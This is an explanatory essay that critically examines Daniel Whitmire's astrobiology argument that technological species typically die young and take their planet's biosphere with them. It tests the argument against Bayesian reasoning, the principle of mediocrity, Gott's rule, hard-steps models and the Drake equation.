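# Whitmire's argument that technological species are typically short-lived

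## What Whitmire argues

Daniel Whitmire is a retired astrophysicist who teaches mathematics at the University of Arkansas. In his astrobiology paper *Implication of our technological species being first and early* (2017), he argued that technological species usually die out soon after they acquire modern technology, and that their planet's biosphere (all its life) dies with them. He based this on two facts about humans, the only such species he had data on, and a rule for generalising from a single example.

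Whitmire, who taught astronomy for 37 years, told the University of Arkansas for a feature on the paper that he used to tell his students that humans must statistically be "the dumbest guys in the galaxy", because they had been technological for only about a century while others could be ahead by millions or billions of years. He dropped this view because it makes humans exceptional. He said that every such claim, including the old belief that humans were at the centre of the universe, has turned out to be wrong. If humans are instead ordinary, most technological species are about as young as ours, and Whitmire concluded that old ones are scarce because technological species typically die young.

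### The premises and conclusions

Whitmire needs two observations and "essentially one assumption" to reach two conclusions:

1. **Observation.** Humans are the first technological species to evolve on Earth.
2. **Observation.** Humans are early in their technological development. They have about 100 years of it behind them, and Earth should stay habitable for land animals for roughly another 1.3 billion years.
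3. **Assumption.** Humans are typical, in both respects, of all the technological species that now exist in the universe.
4. **Conclusion from 2 and 3.** The typical technological species has a short lifetime.
5. **Conclusion from 1, 3 and 4.** The typical technological species takes its planet's biosphere with it when it dies out.

Whitmire reaches 4 through the argument from being early. If humans are typical, then other technological species also tend to be young, and he infers that few of them get to be old. He reaches 5 through the argument from being first. If planets usually recovered after their first technological species died out, others would evolve, and many technological species would be the second or the tenth on their planet. Since the typical technological species is the first on its planet, he infers that planets do not usually recover.

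Whitmire says the argument from being first holds however long the species lives, but it still depends on the other argument. A species that survived for as long as its planet stayed habitable could also keep any successor from evolving. Every technological species would then be the first on its planet, and none would have ruined anything. He sets this possibility aside by pointing to how young humans are, which is why 5 depends on 4.

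The assumption does not extend to the details of human biology. In his example, a technological dinosaur species that evolved in 100 million years on a planet the size of Mars could still be first and early. For his numerical estimates, he also has to assume that Earth's timescales are typical.

### What the 100 years measure

Whitmire defines a technological species as a biological species that has developed electronic devices and can significantly affect its planet's environment. Humans have met this definition for about 100 years, which the University of Arkansas feature counts from the industrial revolution and the invention of radio. The figure depends on the definition. If he had counted from the start of farming, humans would have been a technological species for about 10,000 years, and the same reasoning would give much longer lifetimes.

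Whitmire's assumption that humans are typical helps define the group itself. He included the word "biological" because humans would be unusual if most technological species were non-biological. The word also means that a species could leave the group without dying out, by becoming non-biological, a possibility he does not discuss.

The 100 years are an age, but Whitmire's conclusion is about lifetimes, so he has to infer one from the other. A café that opened three years ago is three years old, but its lifetime, from opening to closing, is still unknown.

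He also compares humans only with extant species, meaning those that exist at a given time. This group over-represents long-lived species relative to all the species that have ever existed, just as a survey of the cafés open on a street today would miss most of those that closed within months.

### The principle of mediocrity

Whitmire generalizes from one technological species to all of them using the principle of mediocrity, which says that without evidence to the contrary, we should assume that we are typical members of a suitable reference class. A reference class is the set of things of which we assume ourselves, or some other item, to be typical. Whitmire gives the example of someone who has examined a single 1999 Acura, knows nothing about any other car, and wants to predict what the rest are like. The best guess is that they resemble the Acura in size, horsepower, wheel diameter and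 so on, and for most such properties the guess will be about right. Whitmire expects roughly 5% of the properties to be atypical. If the reference class contains only identical Acuras, the guess is certain to be right but useless. A wider class makes the guess informative, but also means it could be wrong.

In *The Habitability of Large Elliptical Galaxies* (2020), Whitmire recalls that James Gregory, Isaac Newton and Christiaan Huygens used the idea when they estimated the distance to the star Sirius by assuming that the Sun is a typical star. This gives only a rough figure, since stars differ a good deal in how much light they give off. For the modern principle he cites a 1966 book by the astronomers Iosif Shklovskii and Carl Sagan, *Intelligent Life in the Universe*, and the work of the cosmologist Alexander Vilenkin, who gave the principle its name. In *Quantum Cosmology and the Constants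 of Nature*, Vilenkin imagined many universes with different constants of nature. He reasoned that if our civilisation is typical of all the civilisations in them, our constants should lie near the values that civilisations most often find. He added that such predictions are not guaranteed to be right, and that a few out of a large number will be wrong.

Whitmire defends the principle partly on the grounds that people who bet on it tend to win, a point he credits to Vilenkin's *The Principle of Mediocrity* (2011). Suppose that 80% of the people in a group wear white hats and 20% wear black ones, and that nobody can see their own. If they all bet that they are typical, and so wearing white, 80% of them win, compared with half if they bet at random. Garriga and Vilenkin (2007) give the same justification in general terms in *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse*, arguing that some people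 who assume they are typical will guess wrong, but more will guess right.

Bets of this kind support less than Whitmire needs. In the hat example, the bettor knows the proportion of each colour and bets on the colour of his own hat. Whitmire reasons in the reverse direction, from the colour of his own hat to the colours of all the others.

In his pulsar example, Whitmire does reason in the right direction, from the first case observed to the whole population. A pulsar is the spinning remnant of a star, from which radio pulses reach Earth at regular intervals. When astronomers found the first one in 1967, they had no settled explanation, and alien signals were among the early hypotheses. Its period, the time from one pulse to the next, was 1.3 seconds. Whitmire points out that someone could have used the principle to predict that this period would be typical, meaning within two standard deviations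 of the mean. (The standard deviation measures spread, and about 95% of cases in a bell-shaped distribution lie within two of them.) Astronomers went on to find large numbers of pulsars, with a mean period of about 0.8 seconds and two standard deviations of about 1 second. The prediction would have been correct, since the first pulsar's period was only 0.5 seconds from the mean.

The test was easier to pass than it looks, because no pulsar could have failed it by being too fast. The permitted range runs from 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 seconds to 0.8 + 1 = 1.8 seconds (Whitmire does not calculate the lower limit), and no period is negative. *Morphology and characteristics of radio pulsars* gives periods from 0.0015 to about 8.5 seconds, in two distinct groups: normal pulsars, with a median of about 0.65 seconds, and millisecond pulsars, with a median of 0.0043 seconds. If astronomers had happened to find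 a millisecond pulsar first, it would have passed as typical, with a period about 150 times shorter than a normal pulsar's.

Ages cannot be negative either, so the same problem would arise for technological species. Suppose their ages were spread evenly between zero and a billion years. The mean would be 500 million years and two standard deviations would be about 577 million (again, not Whitmire's calculation), so a species aged 100 years would count as typical, and its youth would not imply that such species are short-lived. Whitmire avoids this by using a stricter test for ages, which counts an age as typical only if it lies within the middle 95% of the distribution, excluding the youngest 2.5% and the oldest 2.5%. The argument from being early depends on this stricter test.

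### When the principle applies

Whitmire says the principle is a guide only where no contrary evidence exists. Critics have objected that humans are not typical of objects weighing between 10 and 100 kilograms, most obviously in the elements they consist of. Whitmire replies that whoever picked this example already knew about humans and rocks, and so had contrary evidence. He says that we know nothing, by contrast, about other technological species. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle that we see no sign of other civilisations despite the vast number of planets. Whitmire does not count it as contrary evidence, because it has many possible explanations.

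Whitmire also accepts that he has to allow for selection effects, the ways in which the conditions for making an observation determine what people observe. A rock you pick up is unlikely to be typical of all rocks, since most are much smaller, but it may well be typical of rocks that people pick up. Similarly, the Sun is more massive than about 95% of stars, but according to Whitmire it is close to the peak of the distribution for stars that could host a technological species. A follow-up letter from 2018 is about whether the youth of our technology is itself a selection effect, because species would tend to ask this question while they are young.

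In his 2020 paper, Whitmire started from a published model in which large elliptical galaxies hold up to 10,000 times as many habitable planets as the Milky Way. He estimated a chance of only about 1% that a random technological species would live in a disk-dominated galaxy like ours. Rather than accept that humans are unusual in this respect, he looked for physical reasons why elliptical galaxies might be barren, such as radiation from the surroundings of their central black holes. In practice, he treats the principle as a reason to doubt theories that make humans unusual.

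Garriga and Vilenkin defend this default against the physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki, who hold that nobody should assume typicality without evidence for it. *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle* rejects the principle as "too ambiguous to be useful", because people are typical of some groups and atypical of others, and *Beyond Mediocrity* (2023) criticizes how readily astrobiologists adopt it. These are objections to a type of reasoning that Whitmire shares with many others, and the first two predate his paper.

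### Bayes' rule

To get from one hat to the rest, one needs a way of weighing evidence. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change one's confidence in a hypothesis, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after considering it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is.

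Yudkowsky (2016) uses a medical test as an example in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*. There are four healthy patients for every sick one, so the prior odds of sickness are 1:4. The test comes back positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, a likelihood ratio of 90/30 = 3. After a positive result, the odds of sickness are 3:4, a probability of 3/(3 + 4), or about 0.43. The patient is still more likely to be healthy than sick, even though the test detects 90% of sick patients, because most patients are healthy to begin with.

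In the argument from being first, Whitmire uses an equivalent form of the rule to go from even odds to probabilities between 0.82 and 0.96. In the argument from being early, he instead rejects any distribution of ages that leaves 100 years outside the middle 95%, whatever its prior odds. Garriga and Vilenkin, one of his sources, are less strict. They hold that a theory that makes us atypical loses likelihood, but that a high enough prior can make up for the loss.

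### How far the conclusion reaches

Whitmire concludes that the typical technological species is short-lived, meaning that it lasts roughly 500 years or less, or up to about 4,000 on a different assumption about how ages are distributed. He allows for exceptions, and notes that if 99% of technological species lasted 100 years and 1% lasted a billion, the average lifetime would be 10 million years and our galaxy might now contain about a million such species.

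That example is hard to reconcile with his own assumption. If both kinds arise at a steady rate, the long-lived ones accumulate and outnumber the short-lived ones by about 100,000 to one at any given time (the calculation is not Whitmire's). Humans would then be among the very youngest existing species, and far from typical. He can allow for long-lived exceptions only if they are far rarer than 1%.

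The whole argument also depends on the assumption that humans are typical. Whitmire acknowledged this, telling the University of Arkansas that if humans are not typical, his old remark to his students was right.

Whitmire's argument can be judged on three points. The argument from being first depends on how much more likely humans are to be first if technological species ruin their biospheres than if they do not. The argument from being early depends on what an age of 100 years can reveal about a lifetime. Both assume that all extant technological species are the right group to compare humans with, so the third point is whether that assumption holds and whether the timing of the question biases the answer.

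## Does being first imply that technological species ruin their biospheres?

To work out how surprising it is that humans are first, Whitmire counts the technological species that Earth could produce while it stays habitable. He thinks none could have evolved before the first land animals, about 360 million years ago, and probably none before the forerunners of the primates, about 60 million years ago. Evolution therefore needed either 360 or 60 million years to produce us. Land animals have another 1.3 billion years left, and dividing the whole period by the time needed gives the number of opportunities, N:

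(360 million + 1.3 billion) / 360 million ≈ 4.6

(60 million + 1.3 billion) / 60 million ≈ 23

If technological species usually ruin their biosphere when they die out, no planet gets a second one, and every technological species is the first on its planet. If they usually leave the biosphere intact, Whitmire assumes that all N opportunities produce a species. Only one of the N comes first, so the probability of being first is 1/N. (Most of Earth's N species would lie in the future, and whether species that do not exist yet belong in the count is a problem of its own.) The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 1/N, which is N, so Bayes' rule becomes:

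posterior odds = N × prior odds

Prior odds of 1:1 become posterior odds of 4.6:1 or 23:1, which are probabilities of 0.82 and 0.96. The web version of Whitmire's paper has a misplaced bracket in an intermediate line, which would give 0.36 instead of 0.82, but his final formula is correct.

The forum post *Fermi paradox of human past, and corresponding x-risks* contains a similar inference. If ten civilisations appear on Earth, we had only a 10% chance of being the first, so our being first makes later ones less likely. This conclusion is weaker than Whitmire's because it does not explain why no others would follow.

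### How much depends on the prior

Whitmire starts with even odds because he assumes no prior evidence. He accepts that a reader who starts with a very low probability of ruin will end with a low one. The table shows the resulting probabilities, but the figures for priors below 0.5 are not his.

| Prior probability of ruin | Posterior if N = 4.6 | Posterior if N = 23 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
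| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

How long Earth will remain habitable matters much less. In the climate models that Whitmire cites, the biosphere lasts another 1 to 3.3 billion years. At 1 billion, N falls to 3.8 or 18, and even prior odds still give a posterior probability of 0.79 to 0.95.

Whitmire suggests that the prior could be higher than 0.5, given human history and human nature, the environmental hazards we face, and the Fermi paradox. But the Fermi paradox does not support a higher prior, because a species that died out and left its biosphere intact would be just as silent as one that destroyed its biosphere as it died out. The silence is at most evidence that technological species are short-lived.

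The amount of damage the hypothesis requires is also a good reason to go lower than 0.5. To explain why we are first, our extinction would have to set evolution back by more than the 1.3 billion years that remain. If humans died out and the other great apes survived, Whitmire reckons that another technological species might need only 7 million years, which would give Earth 187 opportunities. Even the death of all land life would not be enough, because evolution might then need another 360 million years, which would leave room for three or four successors.

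Whitmire's example of such an event is the loss of atmospheric oxygen. Ocean phytoplankton and rainforests stop photosynthesizing, perhaps partly because of rising temperatures, and nothing replaces the oxygen the planet uses up. If all oxygen-breathing life died, evolution would be set back about 2.5 billion years, nearly twice the time Earth has left, to when photosynthetic oxygen first appeared in the atmosphere.

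Whitmire acknowledges the weakness of this scenario. Oxygen would take several thousand years to run out after photosynthesis stopped, and humans and other land animals would die before it was all gone. The damage would then have to continue without humans, through some positive feedback that he does not name. Past catastrophes also weaken the hypothesis. The Permian–Triassic extinction killed about 96% of marine species and 70% of land vertebrates, but life recovered in 5 to 30 million years, by the estimates he cites. He agrees that his argument needs a more extreme event, probably not a natural one. A prior of 0.5 seems generous for an event that nothing in the past 500 million years has matched and for which he has no complete mechanism.

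### Opportunities that come to nothing

The figure of 1/N also has a premise built into it, which is that evolution takes every opportunity it gets. Suppose instead that each opportunity produces a technological species with probability p, and that these species do no lasting harm. The average planet then has Np of them over its lifetime. The proportion of planets with at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^N, and each of those planets has exactly one that came first. Dividing one by the other gives the share of all technological species that are first on their planet:

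share that are first = (1 − (1 − p)^N) / (Np)

When p is 1, this equals Whitmire's 1/N. When p is small, it is close to 1, because most planets that get a technological species never get another. The table uses even prior odds and his larger N of 23, which favours his argument more. Neither the formula nor the table's figures are his.

| Chance that an opportunity succeeds (p) | Share of species that are first, without ruin | Posterior probability of ruin |
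|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.53 |

If p = 0.01, being first is almost no evidence that technological species ruin their biospheres. The argument is still fairly strong at p = 0.5, but it depends on technological species evolving fairly regularly. Whitmire considers the possibility that a technological species is unlikely to evolve even once, but rejects it because of convergent evolution and the timing of our arrival.

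### Convergent evolution

Evolution converges when separate lineages evolve the same trait independently. Whitmire lists the eye, multicellular bodies, flight (which evolved four times) and the appendix (about 30 times in mammals) as examples. He adds that high general intelligence evolved separately in capuchins, baboons, macaques and great apes, and that Neanderthals and perhaps Denisovans, another extinct human relative, had brains that could have produced modern technology. He thinks the path to human-level intelligence looks inevitable from at least *Homo erectus* onwards.

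But no *Homo erectus* would be around to start again. Whitmire's N of 4.6 or 23 assumes that evolution restarts from early land animals or the forerunners of primates, and there is less evidence that a technological species would evolve again from either. His four cases of high intelligence are all primates, and only one of those lineages built electronics. Humans and Neanderthals split about 500,000 years ago, so most of the evolution behind their large brains happened once, in their shared ancestors.

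Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* that a second independent instance of a step would be better evidence, because it would rule out the possibility that the step is astronomically improbable. Biologists think multicellular life arose more than 40 times, but nobody has found a second instance of technology.

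Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) offer a view more favourable to Whitmire in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. They point out that crows and octopuses use tools, and that nearly every ability behind human technology exists in some form in other animals. Human-like intelligence may even have evolved several times among our close relatives, with humans then driving the others to extinction. These points make a high p more plausible but don't establish its value.

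### Whether we arrived early

Whitmire argues that if technological species were improbable, we would expect to have appeared near the end of the land-animal period. We appeared in the first 4 to 22% of it.

This is right if several improbable steps had to happen in sequence during that period, but not if only one did. If a radioactive atom with a half-life of a million years decayed this week, it is as likely to have decayed on Monday as on Friday. Similarly, a single improbable step that happened sometime in the land-animal period had a 22% chance of falling in the first 22% of it. If three such steps had to happen in sequence, the chance of completing them all that early would be 0.22³, or about 1%.

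The 4% figure would be more surprising if it were not measured from the appearance of the primates' forerunners. These were our own ancestors, and measuring from a species' own ancestors tends to make that species look early.

A likely step does predict our arrival time better than an improbable one, though by less than Whitmire suggests. Suppose the average wait for a technological species, once land animals exist, is 360 million years, which is the value that fits our case best. Our arrival when we did is then about 1.7 times as probable as it would be if the step were so improbable that it almost never happened. With the 60-million-year clock, the ratio is about 8. (The calculations in this subsection are not Whitmire's, apart from the 4 to 22%.)

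Snyder-Beattie and colleagues ran a more elaborate test of the same kind. They assumed that intelligence was impossible until vertebrates lived on land, 340 million years ago, and that those vertebrates were impossible until oxygen levels rose, about 800 million years ago. These assumptions made fast rates of evolution more credible, as Whitmire would expect, but over 60% of the posterior probability still went to rates so slow that intelligent life has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of evolving on a planet like ours. That figure depends heavily on their prior, which allowed average waits of up to ten billion billion years. Whatever the prior, the timing cannot exclude slow rates, because however rare intelligence is, only species that evolved it can study the question.

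### Hard steps

We arrived late in Earth's habitable period, about 78% of the way through it if we count from Earth's formation about 4.5 billion years ago. The physicist Brandon Carter proposed an explanation for this in 1983 and updated it in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

In Carter's model, intelligent life requires n hard steps, each with an average wait much longer than the time available. He compares them to throwing two sixes in a row, which is likely in hundreds of throws but unlikely in a dozen. Most planets never complete all the steps. The probability of completing them by time t is proportional to tⁿ, so on the rare planets that succeed, success tends to come late. On average, it comes n/(n + 1) of the way through the habitable period, with the steps spaced evenly before it. That average is 50% for one hard step, 75% for three and 80% for four.

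Carter originally expected Earth to remain habitable for another 5 billion years, which suggested one or two hard steps. When he revised this to about 1 billion years, the best fit was five or six. His candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesizing bacteria, cells with nuclei, sexual reproduction, large animals and humans. He also considered measuring time from when the atmosphere became rich in oxygen, which would reduce the number to one or two, but he preferred to treat the oxygen as a product of the earlier steps.

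Whitmire's argument depends on whether the last of these steps, from animals to technology, is hard. The earlier steps don't matter because, if humans died out and left other animals alive, a successor would not have to wait for life to begin again or for cells to acquire nuclei. If the last step takes 10 billion years on average, for example, a technological species would evolve in only about 0.6% of 60-million-year periods, and being first would tell us almost nothing about whether such species ruin their biospheres. Our late arrival in Earth's history is some evidence that hard steps exist, but it doesn't show that the step from animals to technology was one of them.

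Mills and colleagues doubt that our evolution required the improbable "hard steps" in Carter's model. They argue that each step happened only once environmental conditions allowed it. Humans need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level to live permanently in a place, and open fires need about 88%. Earth has reliably had that much oxygen for only about 400 million years, or 9% of its history. On this account, we evolved late because Earth took a long time to become suitable for us, and we appeared fairly soon after it did. They present this as a testable alternative to Carter's model, not a refutation of it.

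Ćirković, Vukotić and Dragićević (2009), in *Galactic Punctuated Equilibrium*, raise a different objection to Carter, who assumes that biological and astronomical timescales are fixed and independent of each other. They argue that a catastrophe such as a global glaciation could set evolution back to the start, and that several processes link life to its surroundings.

Whitmire's inference is stronger if Mills and colleagues are right, because p could then be high, but it fails if the last step was hard. These works are about how common intelligent life is and do not discuss his argument. However, they leave p uncertain by many orders of magnitude, and his result of 0.82 to 0.96 comes from setting p to 1.

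### Are humans first, and could others follow?

An earlier technological species on Earth would remove one of Whitmire's observations and also be a counterexample to his conclusion, since it would have died out and left a biosphere that later produced us.

Wright (2017), in *Prior Indigenous Technological Species*, thinks geologists would probably have noticed a species that affected the planet as much as we have. Weather destroys most exposed rock and metal within centuries or millennia, but mining scars and depleted ores could last for millions of years, and unnatural isotope ratios from nuclear technology could last more or less forever. But over hundreds of millions of years or more, plate tectonics carries almost everything back into the Earth.

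Schmidt and Frank (2018), in *The Silurian Hypothesis*, are less confident about the geological record. They conclude that we would be unlikely to find objects or fossils from a civilisation more than about 4 million years old. Our own traces will form a layer of ocean sediment only a few centimetres thick, with shifts in carbon isotopes and signs of warming. Natural events, including a sudden warming 56 million years ago, have left similar layers. Plastics, synthetic chemicals or plutonium-244 would be more distinctive, but another species might never have made them. Even so, Schmidt and Frank "strongly doubt" that any industrial civilisation came before ours. Whitmire's observation seems reasonably safe, though it rests more on the lack of evidence for an earlier civilisation than on a record that would be sure to preserve such evidence.

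Whitmire's argument works only if successors are likely whenever the biosphere survives. In *The Case for Technosignatures*, Wright, Haqq-Misra and colleagues (2022) see a "plausible chance" that Earth would produce another technological species after us, since intelligence, tool use, communication and social behaviour are common among animals. They add that the odds would depend on how bad the extinction was and on whether evolution favours technological intelligence. A plausible chance is also compatible with a low p. If p were 0.01 per opportunity, the 22 opportunities after ours would still give a 20% chance of at least one successor.

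A successor might also struggle to find resources. Whitmire replies that metals stay on the planet, and that iron could be easier to extract from the buried remains of our buildings than from ore. Coal, oil and gas could be scarce, but he thinks a new species might begin with wood and go straight to water, wind and solar power. Schmidt and Frank suggest that warming caused by one civilisation could also deprive parts of the ocean of oxygen, causing large amounts of organic matter to be buried and form fossil fuels for the next.

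### A first species that survives

Even if p is high and humans are first, the rival explanation remains possible, in which the first species survives and prevents others from emerging. Mills and colleagues give examples of such blocking in the history of life. For example, the first bacteria to produce oxygen by photosynthesis may have outcompeted any others that were evolving the same ability, which would explain why it seems to have evolved only once.

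Every technological species would be first under both ruin and blocking, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 and being first cannot favour either. Suppose ruin, blocking, and species dying out and leaving room for others each have a prior probability of one third. Being first then raises the probabilities of ruin and blocking equally, to between 0.45 and 0.49 each (again, this is not Whitmire's calculation).

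Blocking can explain our being first only if technological species typically last for hundreds of millions of years, because a species that survived for 10 million years would still leave more than a billion years for its successors. Whitmire can therefore exclude blocking on the grounds that humans are young without assuming lifetimes as short as 500 years. It is much easier to argue against lifetimes of hundreds of millions of years, but his only evidence against them is that we have lasted for 100 years so far.

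## Does being early imply that technological species die young?

Whitmire derives a limit on lifetimes from our age by asking what distribution of ages among existing technological species would make our 100 years ordinary. He tries two distributions, which give upper limits of about 500 and 4,000 years.

### The 500-year and 4,000-year figures

In his first illustration, Whitmire assumes that ages follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 100 years and a standard deviation of 100 years, the largest he allows. Nearly all ages then lie below 100 + 2 × 100 = 300 years, which is 200 years more than ours. He says this is uncertain by at least a factor of two, because ages have a minimum of zero but no maximum, so the real distribution would extend further toward old ages. His final estimate is a lifetime of roughly 500 years or less. He doesn't show the last step, but doubling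 the 200 years and adding our own 100 gives 500.

The argument's weak point is its estimate of the mean age of technological species, which Whitmire sets equal to the age of the only one he has observed. By the same method, a species that had been technological for 1,000 years would get a limit of 5,000 years, and one that had been technological for a million years would get 5 million. Whitmire gives these figures in reply to the objection that only young species would first ask the question.

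A bell curve is also the wrong shape. Every species that is now 100 years old was once 20 years old. If species arise at a steady rate, those aged 100 cannot outnumber those aged 20, since some die in between. A bell curve centred on 100 has more species at 100 than at 20, which would take a burst of new technological species across the universe about a century ago. It also puts 16% of ages below zero. (Neither point is Whitmire's.)

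The second illustration is better because it doesn't assume that the mean age of technological species equals ours. It spreads ages evenly between zero and some maximum, and Whitmire asks how high that maximum can be while keeping our age of 100 years within the middle 95%. The limit is 100/0.025 = 4,000 years, which gives a mean of 2,000 years and makes exactly 2.5% of species younger than we are. If the maximum were a billion years, we would be among the youngest ten-millionth, which Whitmire rejects as far too atypical. But 4,000 years is the largest maximum that passes his test, not a best estimate.

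### Gott's rule

The same number comes out of a rule that the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published in 1993 for predicting how long something will last from how long it has lasted already. The reasoning, as Gott explained in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (2007), is that if you see something at a random point in its existence, there is a 95% chance that you are in the middle 95% of it. At the beginning of that stretch, 1/40 of its life has passed and 39/40 remains. At the end, it is the other way round. So, with 95% confidence:

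past/39 < future < 39 × past

For 100 years of technology, Gott's method gives between 2.6 and 3,900 more years, and a total of at most about 4,000. The upper limits agree because both methods exclude the youngest 2.5%. But Gott compares the present with other moments in the life of one thing, while Whitmire compares one species with others that exist at the same moment. Whitmire cites Gott's 1993 paper only as a source for the Doomsday argument, which estimates how many humans will ever live from the number born so far. Whitmire rejects that argument.

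Gott tested his rule on the 313 world leaders in power on the day his paper appeared. It was right for 295 and wrong for 17, with one case undecided. That is close to the expected 95%, but it is a success rate for the whole group, and the failures are among its youngest and oldest members. Gott makes this point about a sample of 24 dogs, in which only two puppies had a chance of living to more than 39 times their age. The rule predicts that a three-month-old puppy will die by the age of ten, but plenty of dogs live longer than that. If technological species can last for millions of years, ours is still very young, and the rule could fail for us in the same way.

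Gott himself would not use the rule at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests are there to see it begin. He also accepts that records of how long similar things have lasted can give narrower predictions. He applies his rule to intelligent species because no such records exist for them.

The answer also depends on whether one starts from the age of the species or the age of its technology. Gott applied the rule to *Homo sapiens*, which is about 200,000 years old, and got a future of between 5,100 and 7.8 million years. Applying it to the 100 years that humans have been technological gives at most 3,900 years. If technological species end by dying out, as Whitmire thinks, both ranges predict when humans will go extinct, but they don't overlap.

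### From ages to lifetimes

Long-lived species are over-represented among those that exist now. Balbi and Grimaldi (2024) show in *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* that if signals from other civilisations start at a steady rate, the chance of detecting one is proportional to how long it lasts. Likewise, a species that lasts 1,000 years is ten times as likely to exist at a given moment as one that lasts 100.

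This can be turned into an argument for short lifetimes that is better than either of Whitmire's illustrations, because it works for any mix of lifetimes. (The calculation is not his.) Suppose that one technological species arises every ten years. At any moment, no more than ten of them can be under 100 years old. Whitmire's test requires these to be at least 2.5% of the total, so the total can be no more than 400. With one arrival every ten years, 400 species means an average lifetime of 4,000 years. A faster or slower rate of arrival changes both numbers in proportion, so the limit stays the same:

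average lifetime ≤ 100/0.025 = 4,000 years

If technological species arise at a steady rate and we are typical of those that exist, then the average lifespan of all technological species that ever arise is 4,000 years at most. The species that exist now could still include many ancient ones.

Balbi and Grimaldi's model shows how we could be typical by Whitmire's test even if many existing technological species were far older than we are. They assume that signals last between one year and a billion, and that the number lasting L years is proportional to 1/L^α, because longer signals take more energy to maintain. If the lifetimes of species follow the same distribution, with α = 2, 99% of those that arise die within 100 years. Yet at any given moment, about 27% of existing species would be younger than 100 years and about 29% would be older than a million (these percentages are not in the paper).

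If the distribution of lifetimes falls more steeply, with α = 3, Balbi and Grimaldi find that 95% of all signals last less than about 4.5 years and 95% of detected signals last less than 20 years. Whether the universe now contains many old technological species therefore depends on how quickly long lifetimes become rare, which we can't determine from a single age of 100 years.

### The average lifetime in the Drake equation

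The Drake equation estimates the number of civilisations in our galaxy by multiplying the rate at which they arise by their average lifetime, L. Whitmire argues that L could be large even if the typical species is short-lived. In his example, rare species that last a billion years raise the average to 10 million years. *Relative Likelihood of Success in the Searches for Primitive versus Intelligent Extraterrestrial Life* (2018) has a similar example, in which 1% of species last about 100 million years, the rest last less than 10,000 years, and the average is about a million years.

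The arithmetic is correct, since a small minority can dominate an average. But in his example, only about 1 in 100,000 existing species is as young as ours, and his test requires at least 1 in 40.

Whitmire's argument from being early assumes that we are typical of existing technological species, but we are far from typical if L is 10 million years. If we are typical, L is at most 4,000 years, and at the rate of arrival in his example the galaxy contains no more than about 400 technological species instead of a million. His billion-year exceptions could then be no more common than about one in 260,000. Whitmire suggests that a Lévy distribution, which has an infinite mean, would describe this kind of situation better. Applied to lifetimes, it would make the conflict worse, because the share of young species falls as the average lifetime rises.

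### Our age as a lower bound

Kipping, Frank and Scharf (2020) use the same fact about humans much more cautiously in *Contact Inequality*. They ask whether the first civilisation we detect will be older than ours, and they do not cite Whitmire. They infer only that our lifetime must be longer than our current age, A.

They assume that lifetimes follow an exponential distribution with mean τ, which means that a civilisation's risk of ending is the same every year, however old it is. They admit that this is very simple, but it roughly fits the lifespans of biological families in the fossil record. The probability that a civilisation survives past age A is then e^(−A/τ). For τ they choose a prior proportional to 1/√τ, which is meant to assume as little as possible. Multiplying the two gives:

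posterior probability of τ ∝ e^(−A/τ)/√τ

This peaks at τ = 2A, so the most probable mean lifetime is twice our age, or 200 years if A is 100. The peak is weak support for Whitmire because it is a poor summary of the curve, which falls off so slowly on the right that the total probability is infinite unless one sets an upper limit on τ. The expected value of τ is then about a third of that limit, so a limit of a billion years gives an expected mean lifetime of over 300 million years. The peak also depends on the prior. A prior of 1/τ, a common choice for a quantity of unknown scale, would put it at 100 years instead of 200 (this calculation is not theirs).

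Kipping and colleagues have to assume separately that humans are typical. They find that our age would be the median of all civilisations' ages if the upper limit on τ were 9.43 times our age, or about 940 years. That limit would make civilisations millions or billions of years old practically non-existent, which they call "itself a strong assumption".

The two approaches give very different results when used to compare the hypothesis that technological species last 200 years on average with the hypothesis that they last a billion, assuming exponential lifetimes in both cases. If our age of 100 years is only a lower bound on our lifetime, it slightly favours the billion-year hypothesis, by a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, because 39% of species in the 200-year population would have died before reaching that age. If we are instead a random draw from the species that exist now, the same age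 favours the 200-year hypothesis by about 3 million to one. (The calculation is not from either paper.) Our having lasted only 100 years is therefore evidence that technological species die young only if we assume that we are a random draw.

### Typicality in time

Ćirković and Balbi (2019) argue in *Copernicanism and the Typicality in Time* that being typical in time is not well defined. Astronomers can judge whether the Sun is a typical star by comparing it with the average star. Averages over space make sense because the universe is much the same everywhere on large scales, but it changes over time. If it expands forever, star formation eventually stops and its average rate over all of time is zero, so any period in which stars form is atypical. They compare assuming that the present is typical to leaving a football match at half-time because the score is typical enough.

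They explicitly criticise Gott's rule and S. J. Olson's 2017 argument about how likely we are to observe life in other galaxies, which assumes that we live at a typical cosmic time. They also object to the common assumption that civilisations appear at a steady rate over cosmic history.

Whitmire avoids some of this by comparing us only with species that exist now. He doesn't have to average over all of time or guess about the future, and it is meaningful to ask whether 100 years is a typical age today, even if nobody can answer it. But he still needs to know something about the past, because if all technological species had appeared within the last few thousand years, they would all be young, however long they were going to live.

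Even if technological species never died, we could be typical of them only if the rate at which they arose had been growing by a factor of 2.7 every 4,000 years or so (again, not a published calculation). Such rapid growth would be very strange, because the conditions for life in the galaxy change over billions of years. Balbi and Grimaldi replaced the steady rate in their model with one based on the history of habitable planets, and their results stayed essentially the same. Ćirković and Balbi also allow that we can be typical within a limited period when conditions are fairly uniform. A steady rate seems a reasonable approximation over a few thousand years, so the objection that the rate may have changed is much weaker against Whitmire's argument than against arguments about the whole of cosmic history.

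In his 2020 paper, however, Whitmire also compared us with species that do not exist yet, a comparison he had ruled out in his 2017 paper. He asked why we don't find ourselves near an old M-dwarf, a small and very long-lived type of star, trillions of years from now. He took this as strong statistical evidence that technological life is rare around such stars. Ćirković and Balbi's objection applies in full to this argument.

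### Estimates that do not use our age

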